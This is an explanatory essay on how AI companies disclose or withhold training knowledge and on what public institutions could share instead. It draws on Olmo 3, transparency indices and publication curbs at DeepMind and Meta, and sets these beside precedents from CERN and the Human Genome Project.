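# Institutions for publishing AI research that companies keep secret

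## What is there to share, and why might it take an institution?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. They tell the public a good deal about what these models can do but far less about how they made them, since a full account would help their competitors. Everyone else who studies or builds AI works without that knowledge or pays to rediscover it. Some public and non-profit bodies have begun to produce this knowledge themselves and share it freely, and governments and researchers have proposed larger institutions to do the same.

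What such a body could usefully publish depends on how a model comes about, and on what its builders learn along the way.

### From raw text to a working model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of language model development. It documents how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built a family of models, the largest of which has 32 billion weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run it.

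The team started by collecting web pages, academic papers and computer code and removing duplicates. It then chose how much of each source to use, drawing a mixture of about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a cleaned pool of nine trillion. In doing this, the team learned which sources improve which abilities and how often the best documents can usefully be repeated.

In the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token, and each error slightly changes its weights. After the main run, the Olmo team trained its model on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and worked answers, and then on long documents. Developers learn what order to present the data in and how much each error should change the weights, a setting called the learning rate.

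Post-training turns a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then is rewarded for answers that pass a check. Post-training has little theory behind it, as Ettinger and colleagues admit, so they ran stages several times. For the imitation stage alone, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours.

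Testing throughout development also produces knowledge that is easy to overlook. Developers test ideas on small models because large ones cost too much, but small models often do no better than chance on hard tests. The team therefore had to work out which measurements on a small model predict how a large one will perform. A laboratory that knows this can search for good methods cheaply by using small models.

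Training the 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers the cost of applying a finished method but not the research to develop it, which the team did on models less than a quarter of the size.

### The layers of release

A developer can publish or withhold the products of this work separately.

| Layer | What an outsider can do with it |
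|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the main ideas and the claimed results |
| Weights | Run the model, adapt it and examine its inner workings |
| Code | See exactly how training and testing ran, and run them on other data |
| Data | Look for bias, private text, or test questions that slipped into training |
| Full training recipe | Repeat the training, or change one choice and measure the effect |
| Failed experiments | Avoid dead ends, and judge how selective the reported successes are |
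| Staff know-how | Little from a distance; it travels through joint work and job moves |

The training recipe is the full account of how a model was made: the data mixture, code, settings, order of the stages, and experiments behind those choices. It includes several of the other layers, and one missing piece can prevent replication. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that nobody can replicate a model without its original training data, even with the training code and settings. Solaiman adds that developers may withhold the parts needed for replication because of competition, intellectual property or possible misuse.

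Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data or full training recipe. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation, so that others can study and repeat the training. When people talk about "open source AI", they mostly mean open-weight models. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that open weights "provide only the finished artifact".

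*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) grades the openness of AI models by sorting 17 components into three classes. The lowest class requires the final weights, the model's architecture and some documentation, which is enough to use and modify a model but not to reproduce it or confirm all its developer's claims. The middle class adds the code for training and testing. Only the top class requires the datasets and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. None of the components covers failed experiments or staff know-how, so a developer can reach the top class and keep both secret. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, built its definition of open-source AI from 11 of the framework's components, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). Few developers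 meet that definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires.

The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a cheap model to run. Mozilla puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, and a user loses little by not knowing what went into them. But the difference matters a great deal for research. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows bias through every training stage of the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo 2 models, which is possible only because the institute released checkpoints from each one. The study also found that the published final version of the smallest model did not match the last checkpoint of the run it supposedly came from, which nobody could have noticed from the final weights alone.

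A second example concerns reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. Researchers found that open-weight models improved on mathematics tests even when the rewards were spurious. One explanation is that the test questions were already in the training data, so almost any further training would bring out the remembered answers. Outsiders cannot check this when the training data is secret. Ettinger and colleagues released a version of Olmo 3 to allow such checks, with reward-training questions that they had screened against the earlier training data.

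Papers with code attached are often hard to reproduce. SAI, a group co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, tried to rerun the experiments in all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It completed 105 attempts, and more than 80% of the paper's claims held up in only eight. The median attempt cost about $8,900. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, lists code that would not run, missing files, incomplete instructions and results that did not match. Some failures reflect false claims and others missing parts, so they do not prove that most of the papers are wrong. Someone who had worked on the original project could presumably fix some of these failures quickly, and staff know-how is roughly this ability.

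### A model's results and a model's making

A company can publish what a model has produced without publishing how it built the model, as OpenAI has done with its models' mathematical results.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics by an internal model that it had not made public. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Many of the proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, also included ten summaries of the model's reasoning,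 counts of attempted problems and estimates of the computing power used. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by the company's ChatGPT Pro product.

That is a real contribution to public mathematics, but it discloses nothing about the model's training data, its post-training or the experiments behind either. OpenAI could have met every request for detail without disclosing any of this. A week earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine scholars convened at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had set out what companies should reveal. The list in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) includes the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken, the cost, and how many comparable problems the model failed to solve. These items cover how a model reached a proof,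 but not how it gained the ability to do so.

Mathematical results are also unusually easy to check, because a reader can verify a proof without knowing where it came from. But to test a claim that some data mixture makes models more honest, an outsider needs the mixture, the code and enough compute to train a model. A company can thus share its models' discoveries freely without adding to public knowledge of AI research itself.

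### Why markets may supply too little

Economists have a standard argument for paying for research from outside the market. Richard Nelson gave an early version in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the best-known one. It turns on the idea of a public good: something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which users are hard to exclude. In outline:

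1. Knowledge does not run out. If one laboratory learns that a certain order of training stages works, a hundred others can use the finding and the first still has it.
2. The discoverer cannot easily keep others from using it. Products reveal something of how they work, employees change jobs, and patents cover only part of what people learn.
3. So the discoverer collects only a share of the benefit.
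4. A firm that seeks profit pays for research only as long as its own expected share covers the cost.
5. Some research that would be worth its cost to society as a whole therefore never happens.

Nelson was particularly concerned with basic research, whose uses nobody can foresee. If a firm has a narrow range of products, the eventual uses will probably lie in someone else's business. Arrow added that firms shy away from research because it may fail and they cannot fully insure against failure. He also saw that knowledge is hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they have no need to pay for it.

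Arrow's conclusion that firms invest too little in research fits AI less well, because his second premise is weak there. Secrecy about training recipes works fairly well, at least for a while, so firms can expect to profit from what they find, and they are investing heavily. The other half of Arrow's argument fits better. Once knowledge exists, another user costs society almost nothing, so any barrier to its use is a waste. Guarding a discovery well gives a firm more reason to make it but lets fewer people benefit. In AI, the loss is mainly that existing knowledge goes unused. Several laboratories may run the same failed experiment, for example, or safety researchers may study a model without knowing what it was trained on. Underinvestment is still a problem where there is little to sell. Tan and colleagues list several language models for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and other European languages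 that depended mainly on public computing grants.

They also call frontier models impure public goods, because a training recipe is free to copy but expensive to follow, and even finished weights need costly machines to run. They compare these models to a free library so large that readers must hire a guide to find anything. Publishing the recipe is therefore only part of the remedy.

The usual reply to Nelson and Arrow is that firms publish anyway, for reasons of their own, such as attracting researchers, building a reputation, or getting outsiders to improve tools the firm relies on. 虎嗅网, for example, describes leading AI companies that use conference papers to pick recruits even though their staff barely read them. The reply is true, and it shows that markets supply some open knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence that they supply the right parts. A firm that publishes for its own reasons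 will tend to release the parts that bring in recruits and customers and keep those that would help a rival. Companies such as Meta can also stop releasing models or tighten their licences at any time, as Tan and colleagues note.

Here, commercial disclosure pressure means the influence of competition, investors and customers on what a research body publishes, delays or withholds. It can speed up a release as well as delay it. AGMAI asked companies not to treat mathematical results as "marketing vehicles", a complaint about publicity rather than secrecy. A non-profit that relies on a company for money or compute may face the same pressure.

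Arrow concluded that the best level of research would require funding from government or some other body not governed by profit and loss. That does not by itself require a new organisation, since grants to universities or laws that compel disclosure might be enough. The practical case for an institution is that the knowledge described above comes from a standing team with a large cluster of chips, and somebody needs to look after the team's products once the project's funding ends.

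### Three jobs for an institution

An institution can produce knowledge, as the Allen Institute does. This is the only job that can yield every layer, including failed experiments, because the institution owns them all and needs nobody's permission to publish. Its budget limits its reach. What it learns from a model of 32 billion weights may not carry over to much larger systems, and it learns nothing directly about what companies have already found.

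An institution can look after shared assets: code, datasets, checkpoints, test suites, and the standards that define what counts as open. This costs far less than training models, but someone else must first produce and release the assets. AGMAI, for example, asked that AI-generated proofs go into scholarly repositories that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of every change. OpenAI put its October manuscripts in its own collection on GitHub, a commercial code-hosting site, and said it was still exploring community-run alternatives.

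An institution can also negotiate access to what companies know. AGMAI is a small working example. It began when OpenAI approached some of its members about an advisory board, and they chose to form an independent group instead. AGMAI is unpaid and has no power over any company's decisions. OpenAI adopted much of its advice on presentation and disclosure but declined its request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a closer form of access that began in November 2026. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the company's models and safeguards from a secure workplace on its premises, under agreed rules on conflicts of interest and on when they may publish. This kind of access lets outsiders examine frontier systems that no public laboratory could afford to build, but only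 for as long as the company consents.

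## How much do AI companies still publish, and why do they hold back?

An open institute can add the most in areas where companies publish the least. Researchers have measured company openness by counting scientific papers and by scoring what companies disclose about their main models. Both methods suggest that openness has declined, but neither directly measures how much of a training recipe is public.

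### Counting papers

*Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups* (Ioannidis et al., 2026) covers 317 AI unicorns, privately owned startups worth at least $1 billion. More than half had never led a scientific paper. Together the firms produced about one in every 1,000 AI papers in 2025, and a few of them accounted for most of the citations.

This is weaker evidence of secrecy than it looks. The sample excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft, which run large research divisions but are not startups. Many startups build products on other firms' models and presumably have few training methods to hide. Startups outside AI publish little too. In an earlier study of health-care unicorns, reported by Healthcare Dive, the most valuable firm had published six papers on a treatment it was developing, none with more than 50 citations.

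*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) also covers large companies. The team used a language model to read 56,800 papers, the main output of five leading AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. For each paper, the model recorded whether any author worked for a company and whether the paper documented each of seven things that help others repeat an experiment, such as open code, open data and the hardware used. When the team checked 160 papers by hand, they found that the model had classified the authors' affiliations correctly in about 96% of them.

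Industry's share of the papers peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Documentation improved over the same decade, with the proportion of experimental papers that had both open code and open data rising from 11% to 64%. From 2018 onwards, papers with company authors tended to be more thoroughly documented than purely academic ones, but over the whole period the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

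Industry's share of papers can fall even while the number of industry papers rises. Coakley and colleagues write of fewer industry papers, but their chart shows industry's percentage of all papers at conferences that grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. Given that growth, the number of industry papers would have fallen only if industry's share had dropped by more than about 45%. The study also counts a paper as industrial if even one of its authors works at a company.

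Coakley and colleagues suggest that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic work, with code that no longer offers a competitive edge. If so, companies could be documenting their papers better while keeping more of their valuable methods secret. They also estimate that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28% in 2014, but the estimate relies on success rates from an earlier attempt to replicate just 22 papers. SAI had far less success rerunning ICML 2026 papers, although it applied a different test.

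Conference counts also miss much of what companies release. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) looked beyond conferences because some important AI companies do not publish at them directly. Counting papers leaves out blog posts, code and weights, so it would miss the model with 816 billion weights that Meta released in October 2026, which Riley (2026) reported in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Counts can also overstate how much a company shares, since OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts would greatly raise its total.

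### Scoring what firms disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures what companies disclose in any form, not only in papers. It scores 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover how the company built the model, including its data, computing power and methods. Another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what effects that has.

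The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Changes in method explain part of this rise and fall. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit their own reports for the first time, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies. It also added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half.

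But some of the decline is real. Six companies scored lower in 2025 than in 2024: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. New questions might explain the small drops but probably not the largest. Some firms also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

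Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute and how people use their models, so disclosure is worse than average for anyone who wants to study training. Only IBM described its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its model. The same lack of information hampered the research on spurious rewards.

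The index is, however, a poor measure of research output, because a company could publish excellent papers on training methods and still score badly. It awards points for disclosing water use, government contracts and whistleblower protections, and only one point for releasing a model's weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights, and their average score is 30.

### Tighter rules at DeepMind and Meta

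Google DeepMind's recent restrictions on publishing matter because its research has been so widely cited. The company's main AI laboratory today, it produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, and only Meta and the rest of Google had more impact, according to figures published by Sifted.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on publishing "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted by Slashdot). The researcher was referring to Google's 2017 work on the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, including those of its rival OpenAI. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who also described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's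 new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

DeepMind was also slow to document a finished product, releasing a six-page summary of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model three weeks after making the model publicly available. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a letter in which British lawmakers complained that the summary lacked substantive detail about outside testing. They considered the delay a breach of commitments Google had made at an international summit.

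DeepMind has since moved closer to its parent company, Google. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and the executive who took over daily operations reports directly to Google's chief executive. Engineers interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) saw this as a loss of independence. Google disputed that and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Nolan does not report whether the embargo still applies. By November, DeepMind researchers were also protesting against contract clauses that place lifelong restrictions on criticizing the company. Google told Radar Digital that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but the researchers want the older contracts changed too.

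In 2025 Meta began requiring an additional review before its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) could publish papers, as Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. Yann LeCun, FAIR's best-known scientist, considered resigning, partly over the appointment of another chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. In October 2025 Meta announced about 600 job cuts in its AI division, including some at FAIR, according to PYMNTS's *LeCun's Exit Deals a Blow to Meta's AI Ambitions Amid Cost Pressures*. The following month LeCun told colleagues he would leave to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025).

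Yet Meta continued to release model weights. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and in October it released the 816-billion-weight model. A company can therefore restrict its papers while giving away finished models.

### How a reorganisation can reduce publication

A company can reduce what it publishes by moving its researchers to other work, even without a publication rule. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, describes such a case at Microsoft in *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026).

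Langford helped set up AI Frontiers in 2023 as a group of about 50 people within Microsoft Research. The group built AutoGen, publicly available software for coordinating AI agents, and published new training methods as recently as August 2026. In early September Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division that develops models. Langford writes that the division's leaders believed in making models bigger and improving their data, and were "aggressively not research". He could not get his group's ideas seriously considered there and left. He believes the rest of the group's founding leadership left too.

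Langford chose not to return to Microsoft Research, partly because he no longer trusted it to reward good work. This is the account of a manager who resigned over the change, and Microsoft's leaders may well describe it differently. He acknowledges a business case for their approach, because returns from larger models are easier to predict than returns from research.

He also mentions at least four separate efforts within Microsoft to build software for training models, only one of which was open to all of Microsoft Research. The duplicated work that secrecy causes between companies can evidently also happen within one.

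### Who still publishes

IBM is the clearest exception among the companies in the transparency index. It disclosed information on six indicators where no other company did, and it gave outside parties access to its training data.

Some Chinese developers also publish a good deal about their methods. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model explained how the company used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason, and other groups soon built their own versions. The paper included a section on failed approaches, which companies rarely disclose. But DeepSeek did not release the training data, which helps explain why it scores poorly on an index that covers data sources and users, despite contributing so much to research.

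ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also publishes. Langford cites experiments by its research team on a method related to one his own group had published. The results suggest that the method might let a model match one twice its size, which could save the industry a great deal of money if it holds up. The example also shows how a company can gain from publishing, since other firms may test its ideas at their own expense.

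### Why firms publish

Publishing helps firms recruit. Companies compete hardest for young scientists with highly cited papers, many of whom presumably want to keep publishing. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, very highly cited researchers with about five years' experience were 100 times as likely to leave for a company within a year as researchers with ten years' experience and average citations. Non-profits compete for the same people, and the Allen Institute has lost staff.

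However, freedom to publish may matter less to researchers than it used to. The DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan attributed recent departures to aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public. Companies that can offer that kind of money may not need to let researchers publish in order to recruit them.

Openness can also win customers. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were consistently more transparent than those selling to consumers. They do not establish why, but a bank or hospital buying a model has good reason to ask what went into it. Companies can also benefit from releasing free tools, because outside developers who adopt them find faults, build on the software and learn skills that make them useful hires later.

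A company may also give something away because its rivals sell it. A free model limits what rivals can charge for theirs, and giving one away costs Meta relatively little because it makes its money from advertising. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a different reason in an August 2026 essay, where he warned against control of advanced AI by a few companies, institutions or governments. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, notes that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg may be sincere, but giving models away also suits a company in Meta's position.

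### Why they hold back

The most obvious reason companies hold back is that publishing helps competitors. Google's transformer paper helped them on a scale that few companies would want to repeat, and DeepMind tightened its publication rules while investors worried that Google had lost its early lead. Releasing code can give away an advantage even when the paper already describes the method. Coakley and colleagues point out that it lets others start sooner on the next project, which the original researchers may have wanted to do themselves.

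Disclosing training data also carries a legal risk. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had used. Other copyright holders could use a full list of sources to check whether they might have a claim. A company therefore has reason to hide its data even if competitors would learn nothing from it, which may be why training data remains one of the least transparent areas in the index.

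Companies also withhold information for security, since some of it could help people steal or misuse a model. Another worry is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It gives companies a reason to hide even some of what their models write, such as intermediate reasoning. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2026, while Zuckerberg defended the right to learn from anything one can observe. Secrecy also protects revenue, so outsiders often cannot tell whether security is the real reason for withholding something.

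Good documentation also takes time. The companies that prepared their own reports for the transparency index scored considerably higher than the others. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks for a long period to help the company catch up. People working under that pressure will usually put their time into the next model rather than a paper.

### An invented example of the calculation

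Suppose a company discovers a better way to train models (all figures here are invented). While only this company has the method, it makes an extra $40 million a month in profit. Rivals would find the method themselves after nine months. If the company published immediately, they would need only six months to test it and build it into their own models, so they would catch up three months sooner.

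A paper published immediately would help the company recruit several researchers, a benefit worth $10 million. After a three-month embargo, the paper would be a little less impressive, and the benefit would be worth $6 million.

| Choice | Months of exclusive use | Extra revenue | Hiring gain | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Publish at once | 6 | $240 million | $10 million | $250 million |
| Publish after three months | 9 | $360 million | $6 million | $366 million |
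| Never publish | 9 | $360 million | $0 | $360 million |

Publishing immediately gains $10 million in hiring but loses $120 million in revenue. The embargo gives the best result, because rivals who learn of the method in the third month still need six more months to use it, and by then they would have found it themselves. This may be part of the appeal of DeepMind's six-month rule. However, another laboratory may publish the idea first and take the credit.

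Whether to publish depends heavily on how much the lead is worth. If the method brought in only $2 million a month, publishing immediately would lose the company $6 million in revenue but bring hiring benefits worth $10 million, so it would beat staying silent. A company with few paying customers or no lead to protect is in roughly this position, which may partly explain why developers behind the frontier release so much. But DeepMind imposed its embargo while Google was trying to catch up, perhaps because a company that is behind overall may still have ideas the leader lacks.

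Companies seem to have even less reason to publish failed experiments. Publishing them spares rivals expensive mistakes but rarely impresses recruits, so the company gives up an advantage and gets little in return.

The table also leaves out the effects on everyone else. If 100 other laboratories would each save $2 million by reading the paper instead of rediscovering the method, immediate publication would save them $200 million in total. Much of the company's $120 million loss would be a gain for its rivals or for customers who pay lower prices, not a loss to society. Publication could easily be worthwhile for society, but the company would still be $110 million worse off than if it kept the method secret.

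## How did earlier scientific institutes keep their results public?

Three scientific institutions committed in advance to publishing their results rather than deciding case by case. CERN's member governments required publication by treaty, the funders of the Human Genome Project made it a condition of their grants, and the Structural Genomics Consortium made it a founding rule that every sponsor accepts. Their commercial competition ranged from none for CERN to an open race for the genome project.

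### CERN: a duty in a treaty

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded by a treaty dated July 1953 that took effect in September 1954. The treaty's original text requires CERN's experimental and theoretical results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". It also limits CERN to "pure scientific and fundamental" research and related work, and bars it from work for military purposes. The text is printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960).

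The treaty sets no deadline, so CERN could comply and still publish slowly. The duty to publish applies only to CERN. Member states must help scientists exchange information, but each may withhold anything it considers important to its security. Keeping CERN out of military work presumably made the duty easier for governments to accept, since they had little reason to want its results kept secret.

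Each CERN member state pays in proportion to its average national income over three years, and CERN's council of member states resets the shares every three years. Originally no state had to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme. Every state has one vote, however much it pays, but loses it if it falls too far behind on its payments. CERN may accept gifts unless their conditions conflict with its purposes.

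CERN's treaty also forbids staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. Two-thirds of all member states must agree to appoint or dismiss the director. All of them must agree to amend the treaty, so a government that wanted to weaken the duty to publish would have to persuade every other member. If it left CERN instead, the duty would still apply to CERN.

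The same rigidity makes the treaty hard to adapt. The 1953 text specified the two accelerators CERN would build and their energies. In December 1967 the council recommended amendments to allow, among other things, a much more powerful machine, but they took effect only in January 1971. The amended *Convention*, in CERN's own edition, describes the laboratories in more general terms and lets the council set limits on contributions in place of the fixed 25%. It keeps the publication clause word for word.

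That clause has lasted more than 70 years, but no company has tried to sell what CERN gives away. CERN is therefore good evidence that governments can pay for an open laboratory for decades, but much weaker evidence that the laboratory could stay open while competing with companies.

### The Human Genome Project: release within a day

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and aimed to read the full sequence of human DNA, at a planned cost of about $200 million a year for 15 years. It was a network of laboratories, eventually in six countries, that were not bound by a treaty. Two funders, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, held most of the power. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that they paid for 90% of the human sequencing.

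Biologists at the time usually shared data when they published a paper. Since 1992, the Human Genome Project's American funders had required laboratories to release data within six months of generating it. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had led the sequencing of a nematode worm, whose researchers were used to sharing unfinished work. Sulston and Waterston proposed that large laboratories automatically release any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters, preferably every day, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately. This daily, or 24-hour, rule became the core of the Bermuda Principles.

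Genome laboratories released their sequences daily for largely practical reasons. Those working on different parts of the genome needed to know what the others had done, and daily release exposed errors early. It also stopped the largest centres from exploiting their data before anyone else could see it. Another reason was that several companies were trying to patent gene fragments whose function nobody understood, and a sequence that is already public is much harder to claim as an invention.

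Maynard Olson, a leading geneticist, thought the rule was reckless. He argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to work out whether its machine was running properly. The rule's supporters responded by separating unfinished data, which people used at their own risk, from finished sequences, for which the project set a standard of 99.99% accuracy. Many laboratories missed the daily target, and in 1997 some still released data only once a quarter. Maxson Jones and colleagues describe the principles as aspirational. Even so, laboratories released data far sooner than journal publication would have allowed.

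### How the funders enforced it

The show of hands in Bermuda was not binding, but the rule gained force when the Wellcome Trust and the NIH added it to their grant conditions later in 1996. The NIH could not simply ban patents as well, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities patent inventions made with federal money. Instead, the NIH discouraged patents on raw sequence and said it would watch for them.

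The project also discouraged laboratories from withholding data. Laboratories claimed the regions of the genome that they planned to sequence, and from 1997 each could claim only about three times as much as it had released the year before. A laboratory that withheld its data would therefore lose regions to the others.

Germany posed the strongest challenge to the rule. Scientists in the German programme could keep their data confidential for up to six months, and the country's research ministry had promised a group of drug and chemical companies privileged access for three months after that. The ministry had some reason to worry about immediate release, because European patent law had no grace period for inventors who published first, while American inventors could still apply for a patent up to a year after publishing.

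In March 1997 the American funders warned the ministry that a country with such restrictions was not really taking part in the project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing work, threatened to turn down a grant of nearly DM20 million unless he could publish immediately. By the 1998 meeting the ministry had lifted the restriction for its sequencing laboratories. The ministry later told Maxson Jones and colleagues that it could not trace any patent to the arrangement. The companies therefore seem to have gained little from a privilege that nearly led to Germany's exclusion from the project.

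### The race with Celera

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter and his partners announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the human genome sooner and more cheaply than the public project. Celera planned to release data every three months, patent selected genes and sell subscriptions to its database. Some people called for an end to federal funding of the public project, because a company now offered to do the work.

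Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, defended it before Congress that June. He pointed out that nothing bound Celera to its promise of quarterly release, and that its shareholders might later decide against giving data away. The daily release rule, which had divided the project's scientists two years earlier, became one of the main arguments for continuing the project. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding, and the project brought its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003.

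Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the public project continued and declared its work complete in April 2003.

Openness put the public project at a disadvantage, because Celera used the project's data while restricting its own. Between 2001 and 2003, academics could see Celera's sequences free of charge for non-commercial research but could not pass them on. Commercial users had to negotiate a licence. It was public knowledge that the project would sequence all the genes Celera had sequenced by 2003, but drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for Celera's database to avoid a wait of about two years.

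### What did Celera's restrictions cost?

The economist Heidi Williams used those two years to measure how restrictions on knowledge affect later research. Her study, *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2013, covers 27,882 human genes, of which Celera had held 1,682 under its terms for up to two years. For each gene, Williams counted scientific papers on its links to diseases and other traits, and checked whether scientists had found such a link and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene by 2009.

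The simplest comparison is between Celera's genes and 2,851 others that scientists first sequenced in 2001. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 papers each, and the others had 2.1. About 3% of Celera's genes had a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

This comparison is unfair to Celera. Some public laboratories had deliberately started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were probably less promising. Williams therefore adjusted for how many papers had appeared on each gene in each year from 1970 to 2000, which shrank the gap from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33.

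A second comparison follows the same genes over time. When the public project sequenced one of Celera's genes, the restrictions on it ended, while its medical importance stayed the same. Research on these genes increased in the first year after they became free to use. Williams estimates that the restrictions had reduced output by 0.11 papers per gene per year, or about 45% of the average.

The third comparison is the most convincing, because it uses only Celera's genes and the year the public project released each one was close to random. The project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year. But scientists had found links to traits for a smaller share of the genes released in 2003, and that group had still not caught up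 when the data ended in 2009. The results fit the idea that scientists lost a year of research on the genes restricted for longer and never made it up.

Williams sums up the loss as 20 to 30%. The individual estimates all show a loss, but they vary more widely. After the adjustment for earlier papers, the shortfall is about 15% of the average for papers and 23% for diagnostic tests. In the before-and-after comparison, it is 45% for papers.

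Celera's mild restrictions did a lot of damage, even though academics could use the data free of charge. Williams suggests that many academics were unsure what the terms allowed. One scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies had to reveal their idea to Celera to negotiate a licence, and Celera might copy it because it developed products of its own.

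Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, which would make the total loss to science smaller than the study's results suggest. The study also can't establish that the world would have been better off without Celera. If competition sped up the public project, it may have brought forward research on every gene, and that could outweigh two years of restrictions on 6% of them.

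Williams's study also does not test the 24-hour rule, although Maxson Jones and colleagues cite the study as evidence that daily sharing was better for innovation. Williams compared genes that anyone could use with genes that came with conditions. A public laboratory that released its data once a month, without conditions, might have done just as well on these measures. The study is therefore good evidence for free use, but much weaker evidence about how fast a laboratory needs to publish.

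### The Structural Genomics Consortium: rivals who share the bill

In 1994, before Celera existed, the American drug company Merck was worried that other firms' broad patents on gene fragments would get in the way of its own research. So it paid for Waterston's laboratory to sequence such fragments and put them in a public database within 48 hours. Merck got no special access. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences.

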